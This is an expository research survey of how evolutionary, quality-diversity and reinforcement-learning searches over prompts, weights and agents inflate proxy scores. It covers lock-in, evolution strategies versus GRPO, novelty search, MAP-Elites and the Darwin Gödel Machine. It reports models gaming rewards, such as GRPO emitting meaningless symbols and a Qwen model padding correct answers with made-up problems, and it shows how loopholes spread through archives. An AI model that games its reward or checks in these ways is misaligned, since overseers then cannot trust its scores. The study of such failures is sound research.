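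Removing the oldest candidate at each step limits how long a lucky score lasts, but that score can still have a large effect. In a population of 100, a candidate lives for 100 steps. If the program samples 25 candidates per step and the lucky one outscores everything during its life, it will be a parent about 25 times. The rule also discards good candidates, so the search needs a separate record of everything it has tried. It doesn't correct inherited errors, because each child has the same error. The search that found the optimizer Lion removed its oldest programs, and its runs still meta-overfitted.

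### Lock-in and stricter acceptance

In their October 2026 study of Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions, Hu and Tang tested whether keeping lucky scores reduces real progress. Under the basic "greedy" rule, each generation produced four rewrites, and the best-scoring one replaced the current instruction (the incumbent) if it scored higher on the selection questions. Those questions stayed the same for all 20 generations.

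The main experiment had four combinations of model and task, with nine variants of the procedure and eight random seeds for each. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the first run. Before each rewrite, the model saw four of its mistakes. These came from a separate pool of questions, so a larger selection set gave it no extra hints. Hu and Tang measured the real accuracy of the final instruction on another 600 questions that were never used for selection.

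A new version's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's, so if luck raised the incumbent's score, every new version's gain is measured as smaller. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It is weaker if the same luck also raises the new versions' scores, as it might when they are small rewrites of one instruction.

The replacements are consistent with lock-in. When a version replaced an incumbent that had itself won on the same 16 questions, its measured gain was 5.2 points too high on average, whereas a model that assumes fresh questions predicts 9.7. The excess was 1.9 points against a predicted 3.7 with 64 questions, and 0.5 against 1.1 with 256. Challengers needed less luck than the model implies, perhaps because only the better ones could beat an incumbent whose score luck had already raised. But Hu and Tang made this comparison after seeing the data, and it doesn't isolate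 the cause.

Few rewrites were real improvements that could have been blocked. In exploratory runs that scored every version on 600 questions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task. The average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Late in the runs, 14% of the versions were better by up to 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from no improvement, and almost none of them replaced the incumbent.

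Hu and Tang also tried drawing new selection questions in every generation, which stops the incumbent's luck from carrying over. This didn't raise the final gain, though they tried it in only one setting with three seeds. Their theory suggests that when most changes are harmful, a lucky score that carries over can help, because it makes the incumbent harder to replace. Suppose every rewrite is 2 points worse than the incumbent and one wins by luck in a third of generations. On fresh questions, accuracy then falls by an average of 2/3 of a point per generation, or about 13 points in 20 generations, while the log shows a gain at each replacement.

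The other approach is to demand a larger gain before replacing the incumbent. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, s the standard deviation of the true effects, and e here the standard error of a measured gain. Shrinking the gain towards μ, as in the winner's-curse formula, leaves a positive expected effect only if

measured gain > −μ · e²/s²

In exploratory runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the TREC question-classification task, μ was −9.4 points and s was 7.1 after the first generation. If each question contributes a variance of 0.1, within the range Hu and Tang observed, the standard error with 16 questions is 7.9 points and the threshold is 11.7, so a rewrite would need two more correct answers than the incumbent. With 256 questions, the threshold falls to 0.7 points.

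Three stricter rules of this sort failed to beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the rule with a calibrated threshold ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower in real accuracy. Another rule, which chose the best version on half of the questions and required it to win again on the other half, ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower. Both differences might be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, where it lost 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with a larger one. With 16 questions, this test at the 5% level requires the new version to get at least five more right than the incumbent, a gain of 31 points, so it rejects nearly every new version.

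A larger selection set helped more than any of these rules. The final score exceeded real accuracy by 13–20 points with 16 questions, but by only 1–5 points with 256. Real gains also grew on TREC but not on GSM8K, where no variant gained more than 3.1 points. In a later test with 16 questions, loops started from an instruction that was already good. The reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on a set of banking queries, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The study tested only searches over instructions that kept one incumbent at a time, so a search over programs or weights with a large population may behave differently.

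### Rewarding a neighbourhood of weights

An evolution strategy has no survivors. In each round, it scores N noisy copies of one set of weights, uses the scores for a single update and then discards both, so no score carries over to the next round. Qiu and colleagues claim that it is harder to game than reinforcement learning, and they repeat the claim in the February 2026 revision of their study, which adds benchmarks and baselines.

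A copy with noise ε has the weights θ + σε and receives the reward R(θ + σε). The update multiplies each copy's noise by its relative score, averages the results, and adds α times that average to θ. To calculate a copy's relative score, Qiu and colleagues subtract the round's average reward from the copy's reward and divide by the standard deviation of the round's rewards.

*Beyond the Best Guess* explains that evolution strategies aim to maximise the expected reward of perturbed copies of a network, E[R(θ + σε)], which may not be highest where the reward of the unperturbed network θ is highest. Qiu and colleagues argue that a gamed solution usually has few good solutions near it, so the average reward around it is low.

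A one-dimensional example shows when this works. Suppose honest weights earn a reward of 0.8 over a wide region. A loophole elsewhere earns 1.0, but weights just outside it earn nothing. If the loophole extends 0.5σ to each side of its centre, 38% of the noisy copies land in it and the average reward is 0.38, so the honest region scores higher. If it extends 2σ, 95% land in it and the loophole scores higher. The break-even point is about 1.3σ, so the method filters out fragile exploits but not robust ones.

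Many loopholes are robust in this sense. If a scorer counts a missing reply as a success, a model that gives no reply may well still give none after its weights change slightly. The Q*bert network that scored nearly a million points by making the platforms blink is also a direct counterexample, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained it with an evolution strategy.

Qiu and colleagues' second argument is that reinforcement learning samples every token separately, so a long answer offers many chances to hit on one token that games the reward. An evolution strategy instead draws its noise once for the whole answer. They add that there is still no direct evidence for their broader explanation, that noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward.

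#### The conciseness experiment

The main evidence comes from training a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to give shorter answers. The reward depended on length, not on whether the answer was right. The experiment compared the evolution strategy with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO can include a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model's outputs. This distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is zero if the outputs haven't changed.

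The table gives averages over four runs of 1,000 iterations, with the standard deviation of the reward between runs.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Gaming observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 | Yes |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 | No |
| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 | No |
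| Evolution strategy, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 | No |

When GRPO gamed the reward, it produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards without any penalty, stayed closer to the original model and never gamed the reward this way. Its users wouldn't have to search for the right penalty weight, β.

Still, the evidence is thin. The averages leave out the gamed runs, and the table doesn't list how many there were. The table covers eight runs of the evolution strategy, and even if none of them gamed the reward, the true rate could be as high as about 31%. GRPO didn't game the reward at the two higher penalties either. Qiu and colleagues say that the reward varied 15.5 times as much between GRPO runs as between runs of the evolution strategy, but they divided the largest GRPO figure by the smallest one for the evolution strategy. The ratio of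 the averages is about 9, which is still large.

The experiment also tested only one kind of exploit. A string of symbols is very unlike normal text, and it's plausible that few nearby models produce one. A fairer test would try both methods on several exploits, from fragile to robust, and vary σ. If the neighbourhood argument is right, the evolution strategy should avoid the fragile exploits when σ is large and start to use them as σ shrinks.

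#### Replication and forgetting

No independent test of the claim about gaming seems to have appeared by October 2026. Other groups have examined related claims, with less favourable results. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared the same evolution strategy with GRPO on four mathematics and reasoning tasks, using two small models. GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper describes the gap as 3–4 percentage points, which fits most of the results, but on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the Llama model scored 15.2% with the evolution strategy and 37.6% with GRPO.

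They then checked whether training on Countdown damaged other abilities. Their Qwen model had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 iterations. As the evolution strategy continued, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, kept falling, to about 10% below its best, while it stayed stable with GRPO. After 500 iterations, the evolution strategy had also moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from the original model as GRPO had.

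This forgetting looks more like genetic drift than gaming, because fitness had stopped rising. The update rule can produce such drift. If a change in some direction has no effect on the reward, the update in that direction is random noise with a standard deviation of α/√N. With the values Qiu and colleagues used, 30 copies and α = 0.0005, each weight moves randomly by about 0.00009 per round and 0.0029 after 1,000 rounds, almost three times σ. The reward does not correct this movement, even if it harms a skill outside the training task.

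The same calculation explains another finding by Abdi and colleagues, who counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by less than a millionth. By that standard, GRPO left about 95% of the weights unchanged, whereas the noise in a single round of the evolution strategy would change about 99% of them. Using 3,000 copies per round instead of 30 would cut the drift to a tenth but require 100 times as much computing per round.

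Researchers disagree about whether so much movement does harm. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning (2026)* suggests that a large shift in the whole model need not change its behavior widely. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry (2026)* cites earlier work in which forgetting correlated with KL divergence from the original model. By that measure, the evolution strategy did better than GRPO in the conciseness experiment. But KL divergence measured on one kind of prompt can miss changes on others, and Abdi and colleagues tested retention with only one benchmark and a much smaller model.

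The dispute matters because Qiu and colleagues suggest that models trained this way are less likely to lose their ethical guardrails. A model can lose a guardrail through gaming, if dropping it raises the reward, or through drift, if the reward doesn't depend on it. Averaging over a neighbourhood protects at most against fragile forms of gaming. Protecting against drift requires the reward to include a test of the behaviour the designers want to keep.

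## Adding a reward for novelty: how it is computed and what it changes

All the selection rules described so far rely on the fitness score, so a candidate with a falsely high score tends to leave more children. Some searches add a novelty reward, a score for behaving unlike the candidates seen so far, and a few ignore fitness entirely when they choose parents. Researchers invented novelty rewards to solve an older problem, in which fitness leads the search into a dead end even though the scorer has no bugs, rather than to prevent gaming.

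### Deception

A task is deceptive if steps towards the goal score worse than steps towards a dead end. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress.

They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that show the direction of the goal. Fitness is a constant minus the straight-line distance between the robot's final position and the goal. Suppose a dead end stops 20 units short of the goal, while the correct route first takes the robot to a point 130 units from the goal. A network that has learned only the first half of the correct route then scores 110 points less than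 one that drives into the dead end, so the search will probably drop it before any of its descendants can finish the route.

The network in the dead end fits the definition of gaming because it has raised its fitness without getting any better at solving the maze. But a network that reaches the goal still scores higher than one in any dead end. A loophole can be worse, because a network that exploits it may outscore one that actually solves the task.

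### Measuring novelty

Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, replaces fitness with novelty when it chooses parents. The experimenter first picks a behaviour descriptor, the measurements that describe what a candidate did. In the maze, this is the robot's final position. The novelty of a candidate x is its mean distance to the k nearest other candidates:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

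Here μ₁ to μ_k are the candidates with the most similar descriptors, drawn from both the current population and an archive of past candidates.

Suppose k is 3, the archive is empty, and four robots on a straight track stop at positions 2, 3, 4 and 10. The robot at 10 is 6, 7 and 8 units from the others, so its novelty is 7. The robot at 3 is 1, 1 and 7 units from the others, so its novelty is 3. The search therefore gives the robot at 10 priority as a parent, whether or not the goal lies in that direction.

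Some generations later, the current population stops elsewhere, but the archive holds robots that stopped at 9, 10 and 11. A new robot that stops at 10 now has distances of 0, 1 and 1, so its novelty is 0.67. A fixed fitness function would give it the same score as before, but the novelty reward for a behaviour shrinks as more candidates show it.

Without an archive, a population can fill one region, move to another and later return to the first as if it were new. The original rule admits a candidate to the archive if its novelty is above a threshold. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) explain in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* that the program raises this threshold when too many candidates get in and lowers it when too few do.

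Choosing archive members at random seems to work better. In *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* (2015), Gomes, Mariano and Christensen tested different archives and values of k on six mazes, with 30 runs per maze for each setting. Random archives gave the highest success rates and the most even exploration. For every type of archive, a k of 15 was either the best value or not significantly different from the best. Searches with no archive did reasonably well when k was small, but worst of all when they averaged the distance to the whole population of 200.

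A simple case suggests why. Suppose half the population sits at position 0 and half at position 10. A newcomer at 0 and a newcomer at 5, where no network has been, both have a mean distance of 5 to the whole population. If the score uses only the three nearest neighbors (k = 3), the newcomer at 0 scores 0 and the one at 5 scores 5.

In a maze, novelty search only has to cover the places where a robot can stop. There are far fewer of these than possible networks, which are too numerous to try, because a vast number of different networks make the robot stop in the same place. More random variation isn't a substitute for the novelty reward. In Gomes and colleagues' experiments, higher mutation rates made novelty search explore the mazes less evenly, with a correlation of −0.96 for one evolutionary algorithm and −0.88 for another.

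### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of the NEAT algorithm. One selected parents by novelty and one by fitness. The third gave every network a random score, as a control for drift. The table shows how many runs found a network that reached the goal.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty | Fitness | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
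| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

On the hard maze, selecting for fitness was no better than selecting at random. On the medium maze, both searches always solved it, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness search needed 56,334. Novelty search also found simpler networks there, averaging 25 connections instead of 67.

Success on the hard maze didn't require keeping every entry in the archive. When Lehman and Stanley limited the archive to the latest 250 entries, all 40 runs solved the maze in about as many evaluations as before.

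The third row shows a case where novelty gave no significant advantage. With two outer walls removed, a robot can leave the maze and stop anywhere in a large empty area. A slight change of direction is enough to make it stop somewhere new, so the search can collect novelty rewards indefinitely without learning to get round a wall. In the closed maze, by contrast, the easiest way to reach a new place is often to steer better.

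Rewarding novelty also gives little advantage when the fitness score already leads toward good solutions. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, evolved controllers for swarms of identical robots that had to gather in one place or take turns at a charging station. In the set-ups where fitness was not deceptive, novelty search found solutions about as good as those from ordinary fitness-based search. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on a misleading fitness score and a set of behaviours small enough to explore.

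These experiments used an exact test of success, whether the robot stopped within five units of the goal, and that test never accepted a false solution. So while the experiments show that novelty can get a search past a dead end, they can't show what happens when a scorer does accept a false solution.

### Combining novelty with fitness

When selection uses novelty alone, fitness does not affect which candidates breed. A candidate that scores a million through a loophole gets as many children as an equally novel one that scores zero. The designers still need some measure of success to stop the search or choose a winner, and a loophole in that measure can mislead them.

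A simple compromise is a weighted sum:

score = (1 − w) · F + w · N

A candidate's score is (1 − w)F + wN, where F is fitness and N is novelty, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on novelty. Suppose a loophole gives F = 1, but the candidates using it have become so common, and behave so much alike, that their novelty is zero. They each score 1 − w. A candidate that doesn't use the loophole and has F = 0.6 and N = 0.5 beats them if w is above about 0.44. At w = 0.5 it scores 0.55 to their 0.5, but at w = 0.25 it scores 0.575 to their 0.75. With enough weight on novelty, a loophole can spread while it is rare but loses its advantage before it takes over.

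If the program rescales the scores in each generation so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, a single false score of 10 billion, like those in the circle-packing searches, pushes F to practically zero for every correctly scored candidate. Almost only novelty then separates the good candidates from the bad ones. Replacing the scores with ranks before adding them avoids this.

Another approach treats fitness and novelty as separate objectives. The algorithm NSGA-II first looks for candidates that no other candidate dominates. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The candidate with the highest fitness always qualifies unless another ties with it and is more novel, so if a loophole gives the highest score, at least one candidate that exploits it will stay in the population. However, if several candidates get the same false score,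 the most novel of them dominates the rest, which limits how many stay. The most novel candidate in the whole population also stays, even if it is useless.

Fitness can also serve as a minimum standard. Candidates below the standard can't breed, and those above it compete only on novelty. Exploiting a loophole to inflate a passing score therefore gains nothing, but a useless candidate can still breed if a loophole lifts its score above the standard. The standard is also hard to set. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen note that selection is effectively random if no candidate meets it, and that a very strict standard wastes evaluations because most mutations produce candidates that fail it.

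A later variant raises the threshold as the search progresses. In the version that Gomes and colleagues tested on the six mazes, the threshold was the median fitness of the current generation. This makes a loophole more damaging, because once more than half of the population uses it, the median is the inflated score it produces, and no candidate without it can meet the threshold.

That study compared these rules, except for the fixed minimum standard, and also tested fitness alone. Weighting fitness and novelty equally and treating them as two separate objectives solved the mazes most often. These two methods did not differ significantly from each other, and both did significantly better than the other rules tested. Putting 75% of the weight on novelty was little better than using novelty alone. The rising standard did better than novelty alone in the less deceptive mazes but worse in the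 most deceptive ones, probably because the correct route through those mazes begins with positions whose fitness falls below the median.

So giving fitness some weight helped, at least in mazes where it accurately measured the distance to the goal. With a faulty fitness score, the best weight on novelty might be higher, but these experiments can't show by how much.

### One winner for each kind of behaviour

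A single ranking makes very different candidates compete. If the fitness score is speed, it is hard to find the fastest heavy robot in a population full of light ones. Quality-diversity search solves this by keeping the best candidate found for each kind of behaviour. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the simplest version, MAP-Elites.

The user chooses a few descriptors, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The program fills some cells with random candidates. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, mutates a copy of the candidate in it, and measures the child's fitness and descriptors. If the cell matching the child's descriptors is empty or holds a candidate with lower fitness, the program puts the child there. Otherwise it discards the child.

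MAP-Elites compares fitness only between networks in the same cell. It picks each parent's cell without using the scores. Its archive is the whole population and supplies every parent, whereas the archive in novelty search is only used to measure distances.

Mouret and Clune tested the method on networks that take eight pixels as input and output whether there is an object on both the left and the right half. Fitness was the share of correct answers over all 256 possible images. The two descriptors were a network's total connection cost and its modularity, meaning how far it divides into separate parts. In 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, or an earlier method that compares each candidate with its 15 nearest neighbours. It also found better single networks than the ordinary algorithm, which searched only for the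 best one. Mouret and Clune think this is because the task is deceptive. They published these results as preliminary and planned to redo all the experiments.

The lineages of four randomly chosen winners help explain the result. They often passed through many distant parts of the grid, so a search that tried to improve only one region might have missed these winners.

#### How a loophole spreads across the grid

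Suppose all 100 cells of a grid are full and one occupant uses a loophole to score higher than any network that doesn't use it. If the loophole always produces the same behaviour, the occupant's descendants can never leave that cell. The cell supplies 1% of the parents, no matter how high its occupant scores.

More often, some children will behave differently from their parent. Let m be the fraction of gamed children that land in another cell, chosen at random, and let p be the share of cells that the loophole holds. Each gamed child that reaches an honest cell takes it over, so for every 100 children the search produces, p grows by about

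m · p · (1 − p)

Starting from one cell, the loophole spreads to half the grid after about 460/m children, where m is the fraction of children that change cells. That is 920 children if half of them change cells, and 4,600 if a tenth do. With tournaments of five in a population of 100, the same loophole spreads to half the population in fewer than 300 children. The real difference may be larger, because the winners in Mouret and Clune's experiment mostly descended from parents in nearby cells, and a loophole spreads more slowly if it can only move to nearby cells.

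The grid also makes some loopholes easier to spot. If the candidates in neighbouring cells score 60, 62 and 61, and the one between them scores 95, that candidate is worth inspecting first. This works only while the loophole is confined to a few cells.

MAP-Elites cannot correct a false score once it is on the grid, because only a candidate with a higher score can replace the occupant. Scores that are too high by luck persist for the same reason. If 50 equally good candidates land in one cell during a search, the one that stays has a stored score about 2.2 standard errors too high. An ordinary search has one winner with this problem, but a grid with 1,000 cells has up to 1,000. Re-scoring the occupants from time to time would reduce the error but would require extra evaluations.

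### The Darwin Gödel Machine with and without its archive

Zhang and colleagues also give their search a "novelty bonus", but it measures something else. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every coding agent that can still edit code, and picks parents from this archive with a probability proportional to

weight = 1/(1 + exp(−10(a − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

Here a is the fraction of benchmark tasks the agent solved, and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours agents with high scores. The second, called the "novelty bonus", favours agents with few such children, but neither factor compares what different agents do.

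| Agent's score | Children | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 9 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.98 |

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks starts out ten times as likely to become a parent as one that solves 20%, but it loses this advantage by the time it has about nine children. Above 50%, raising the score helps less, so a false score of 90% only doubles an agent's chances compared with a true score of 50%. Agents with perfect scores can't be parents, presumably because they have nothing left to improve on the benchmark. This rule also prevents agents from passing on a loophole that gives full marks, but they could still pass on one that gives 90%.

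The discount for having children does less to stop an inherited loophole than a novelty distance might. Suppose an agent with a false score of 90% has five children that share the loophole. Its own weight drops from 0.98 to 0.16, but each child starts at 0.98, so the family's total weight rises to about 5.1. With a novelty distance, the search could detect that all six agents behave alike and reduce all their weights.

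To test the value of the archive, Zhang and colleagues ran two other versions of the search. One had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code. The other always modified the agent with the best score.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any search | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Latest agent only, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
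| Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it also didn't select for fitness. If an edit made the agent worse but left it able to edit code, the next edit had to start from the worse version. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of keeping old agents from the benefit of choosing good ones. The version that always modified the best agent is a better test, and it suggests that modifying other agents too added about 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot.

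Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference on Polyglot. Three runs of the full method averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and the best-agent version scored 30.0%, well below the usual range. But three runs give only a rough estimate of that range, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs for SWE-bench, where one run takes about two weeks.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent includes two steps, at iterations 4 and 56, where a new agent scored below its parent. A search that always modified the best agent would have ruled out both. These steps may be examples of deception, in which a change is useful only after a later one builds on it. Since most agents attempted no more than 60 tasks, bad luck could also explain some of the drop.

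All the scores in the table come from tasks that the searches used for selection, so they show that the archive helped to raise fitness, but not which search had the smallest proxy gap. Measuring that would require running each version's winner on tasks that none of the searches had used. Zhang and colleagues ran the full method's winner on all of Polyglot, but they give no such result for the other two versions.

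### The effect on the proxy gap

A novelty reward can keep a population's average proxy gap small without reducing the winner's gap. Suppose a loophole lifts a candidate with a true score of 30 to a fitness of 95, a gap of 65 points, while candidates that don't use it have a gap of 5. After tournaments of five have spread the loophole to 99.8% of the population, the average gap is 64.9 points. If a novelty reward or a grid holds the loophole to 1%, the average is 5.6. In both cases, designers who choose the candidate with the highest fitness get one with a gap of 65.

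The variety that gets a search out of a dead end may even make it more likely to find a loophole, since each new kind of behaviour is another chance to trigger a fault in the scorer. A novelty reward also rewards new exploits as well as new solutions. The novelty reward can itself be gamed if the behaviour descriptor is poor.

When somebody finds the fault in the scorer, the designers don't have to start again. They can repair the scorer, re-score the archive of alternatives that the novelty reward preserved, and continue from the best candidate that did not exploit the fault.

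## How novelty rewards are gamed

Designers add a novelty reward to favour candidates that solve the task in a new way, but the program gives it for any difference in the behaviour descriptor. Suppose three candidates answer a question, and the search gives fitness and novelty equal weight.

| Candidate | Fitness | Novelty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the usual method | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| B, the same answer as A plus random text | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
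| C, a different method | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The novelty reward was meant to favor candidates like C. Without B it would work, since C scores higher than A whenever novelty has more than a quarter of the weight. But B scores higher than both. B also leads C on both fitness and novelty, so C would still lose to B if the weights were changed or the two scores were treated as separate objectives. A descriptor that ignored text after the answer would put C first, because B's novelty would fall to 0.2 and its total to 0.50.

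### Correct answers followed by irrelevant text

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) encountered something very close to this example in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*. They used reinforcement learning, not evolution, but their reward also added a score for quality to a score for being different.

A small Qwen model wrote several answers to each GSM8K math problem. A second model turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The diversity score came from the determinant of the table of similarities between the answers. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones.

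When the quality score checked only the final answer, the model learned to answer correctly and then add irrelevant text. In one example, it correctly worked out that a girl had 110 coins, then started on a multiple-choice question about powers of five. The extra text did not lower the score of a correct answer, and it made the embedding different.

Chen and colleagues tried a relevance filter, which multiplied the diversity score by the similarity between the problem and the response. The model gamed this filter too. After correctly adding up a man's lunch and coffee breaks, it made up a second problem about how long the same man walked his dog. Because the second problem was about the same man, the response still scored as similar to the original problem.

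The padding stopped when a reward model, a network that judges the whole response, replaced the answer check. Pass@10, the share of problems for which at least one of ten answers is right, is a useful test of the remaining variety because a real alternative method can raise it while padding can't.

| Training method | Share of four-word sequences that are distinct | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no diversity reward | 0.32 | 87.9 |
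| Determinant reward | 0.42 | 91.2 |
| Reward for varied choice of tokens | 0.38 | 92.6 |
| Reward for unlikely answers | 0.86 | 80.4 |

The model with by far the most varied wording solved the fewest problems. The table doesn't show how much results varied between training runs, so the small difference between the two middle rows may be chance.

The way a reward combines distances can also be gamed. Chen and colleagues trained models to recommend a city and asked each one 100 times. The model trained without a diversity reward recommended Tokyo 97 times. The model rewarded for the average distance between pairs of answers recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times. The model trained with the determinant reward recommended 11 cities, though three of them made up 86 of the 100 answers.

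Rewarding the average distance between pairs of answers favours two clusters over an even spread. If four answers lie on a line from 0 to 1, placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing them evenly gives 0.56. Novelty search mostly avoids this problem because it measures each candidate's distance to its nearest neighbours, which is close to zero inside a cluster.

### Descriptors that measure the wrong thing

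Any irrelevant measurement in the descriptor, not just random text, lets a candidate earn novelty without getting closer to solving the task. Kistemaker and Whiteson showed this in 2011 with a very simple search. Their candidates were the positions of four points on a 100 by 100 grid rather than networks. All the points started in one corner, and the task was to move the first point to the opposite corner. The other three points had no effect on success.

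The search selected only for novelty. Kistemaker and Whiteson ran it 70 times with each descriptor and stopped a run after two million evaluations.

| Positions in the descriptor | Result |
|---|---|
| First point only | 63,440 evaluations on average |
| First point and two irrelevant points | 21 of 70 runs failed |
| First point and three irrelevant points | 29 of 70 runs failed |
| First point, with equivalent positions merged | 27,427 evaluations on average |
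| First point, with unlike positions merged | 64 of 70 runs failed |

Moving an irrelevant point to a new position earned as much novelty as moving the first point, which had to reach a corner. One point has 10,000 possible positions, but three points have a trillion combinations, so a search can keep finding new combinations without moving the first point closer to its corner. Most runs still succeeded, because the first point also moved around and only had to reach its corner once.

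The last two rows show the effect of treating different positions as the same. In the fourth row, the descriptor merged each position with its mirror image across the line from start to goal. The two positions are equally far from the goal, so this halved the space without losing anything useful. In the fifth row, the mirror line ran between the other two corners, so the descriptor merged the goal with the start. The whole population began at the start, so a point that got close to the goal looked as if it had hardly moved.

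Kistemaker and Whiteson also evolved neural networks to steer robots through mazes. As the descriptor, they used either the robot's final position or its position at eight moments. The final position worked better in one maze, and the two descriptors did not differ significantly in another. In a star-shaped maze with many narrow corridors, the final position did much worse. They suspect that many robots got stuck in the same corridors in different ways, which the final position couldn't distinguish. So extra measurements aren't always harmful, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones are irrelevant.

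Pugh and colleagues (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, compared two behaviour descriptors for maze robots. One was the robot's final position. The other was the direction the robot mostly faced (north, east, south or west) in each fifth of the run, which gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours. A robot can show any of these without reaching the goal.

Researchers ran each of 15 methods 20 times on an easy maze and on two hard ones with several routes to the goal and many dead ends. In both hard mazes, every search that used only facing direction made significantly less progress than a search for fitness alone. In the harder of the two, only one of these direction-only searches found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. All the searches that used final position, alone or with direction, did significantly better than fitness alone.

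MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate for each kind of behaviour in a separate cell. In the easy maze, three runs filled all 1,024 cells, a complete success by that count, but reached only 41%, 66% and 77% of the maximum total score. Many of the cells held robots that drove around inside the main dead end, facing different ways.

People often want variety in a feature that has little to do with success, such as a robot's number of legs. Pugh and colleagues suggest using two descriptors in the same search, one for the variety people want and one that leads towards the goal. One such combination was among the best methods in all three mazes at collecting good robots that faced many different directions. To check the second descriptor, they suggest running novelty search with it alone on a task where fitness search fails. If novelty search does no better, the descriptor probably doesn't lead towards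 the goal.

### Randomness that looks new every time

If many candidates added the same irrelevant text, their novelty would fall as they became common. A candidate that generates new random text on every run avoids this loss. Reinforcement learning researchers call this weakness the noisy-TV problem, because an agent rewarded for observations it failed to predict can end up watching static on a screen.

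Randomness stays novel for longer when the descriptor has more measurements. If n random points fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the distance from a new random point to its nearest neighbour shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/d). The table shows how much of that distance remains when an archive grows from 100 entries to 10,000.

| Measurements in the descriptor | Distance that remains |
|---|---|
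| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 20 | 79% |
| 1,500 | 99.7% |

A robot that stops at random places in a closed maze therefore runs out of new places fairly soon. A text embedding can have about 1,500 dimensions, and random text won't fill them all evenly. Its novelty would fall faster than in the last row, but could still last longer than most searches run.

To detect novelty that comes from randomness, the program can run a candidate twice with different random seeds and measure the distance between the two runs. If that distance is as large as the candidate's distance from its neighbours, its novelty is due to noise. Running every candidate twice doubles the computation, but the program could do it only for candidates about to enter the archive or become parents.

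The test misses a program with a fixed random seed in its code, because the program produces the same random text on both runs and so looks consistent. If a mutation changes the seed, the child program produces completely different text, so the search can keep earning novelty rewards by changing one number.

### Loopholes that behave unusually

A loophole normally spreads because it raises fitness. Under a novelty reward, it can spread even if it doesn't raise fitness, because broken behaviour is often very different from working behaviour and so scores as novel.

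Suppose robots in a closed maze usually stop about 5 units from their nearest neighbours, and a simulator fault throws one robot through the wall to a point 900 units from any other. Its fitness is very low because it is so far from the goal. But a search that rewards only novelty will often select it as a parent, and its children may land in different parts of the empty space outside, where they are novel too. If the program rescales novelty so that the highest value is 1, the ordinary robots' scores drop to about 0.006, just as a huge false fitness score shrinks the other robots' rescaled fitness.

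In a MAP-Elites grid, a robot that doesn't work may land in a cell that no working robot can reach. It has no competition there, so it keeps its place however low its fitness is and becomes a parent as often as the robot in any other cell.

If every crashed program gets a descriptor of all zeros, the first crash may look very novel, but later ones won't. Faults that produce a different result each time are more dangerous because they can keep earning novelty rewards.

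The program can reject impossible behaviour before it calculates novelty. For example, it can reject any run in which the robot ends up further from the start than its top speed multiplied by the run's duration. This would catch the robot thrown 900 units but not one that slips through a wall into the next corridor, because a robot could also reach that corridor without going through the wall.

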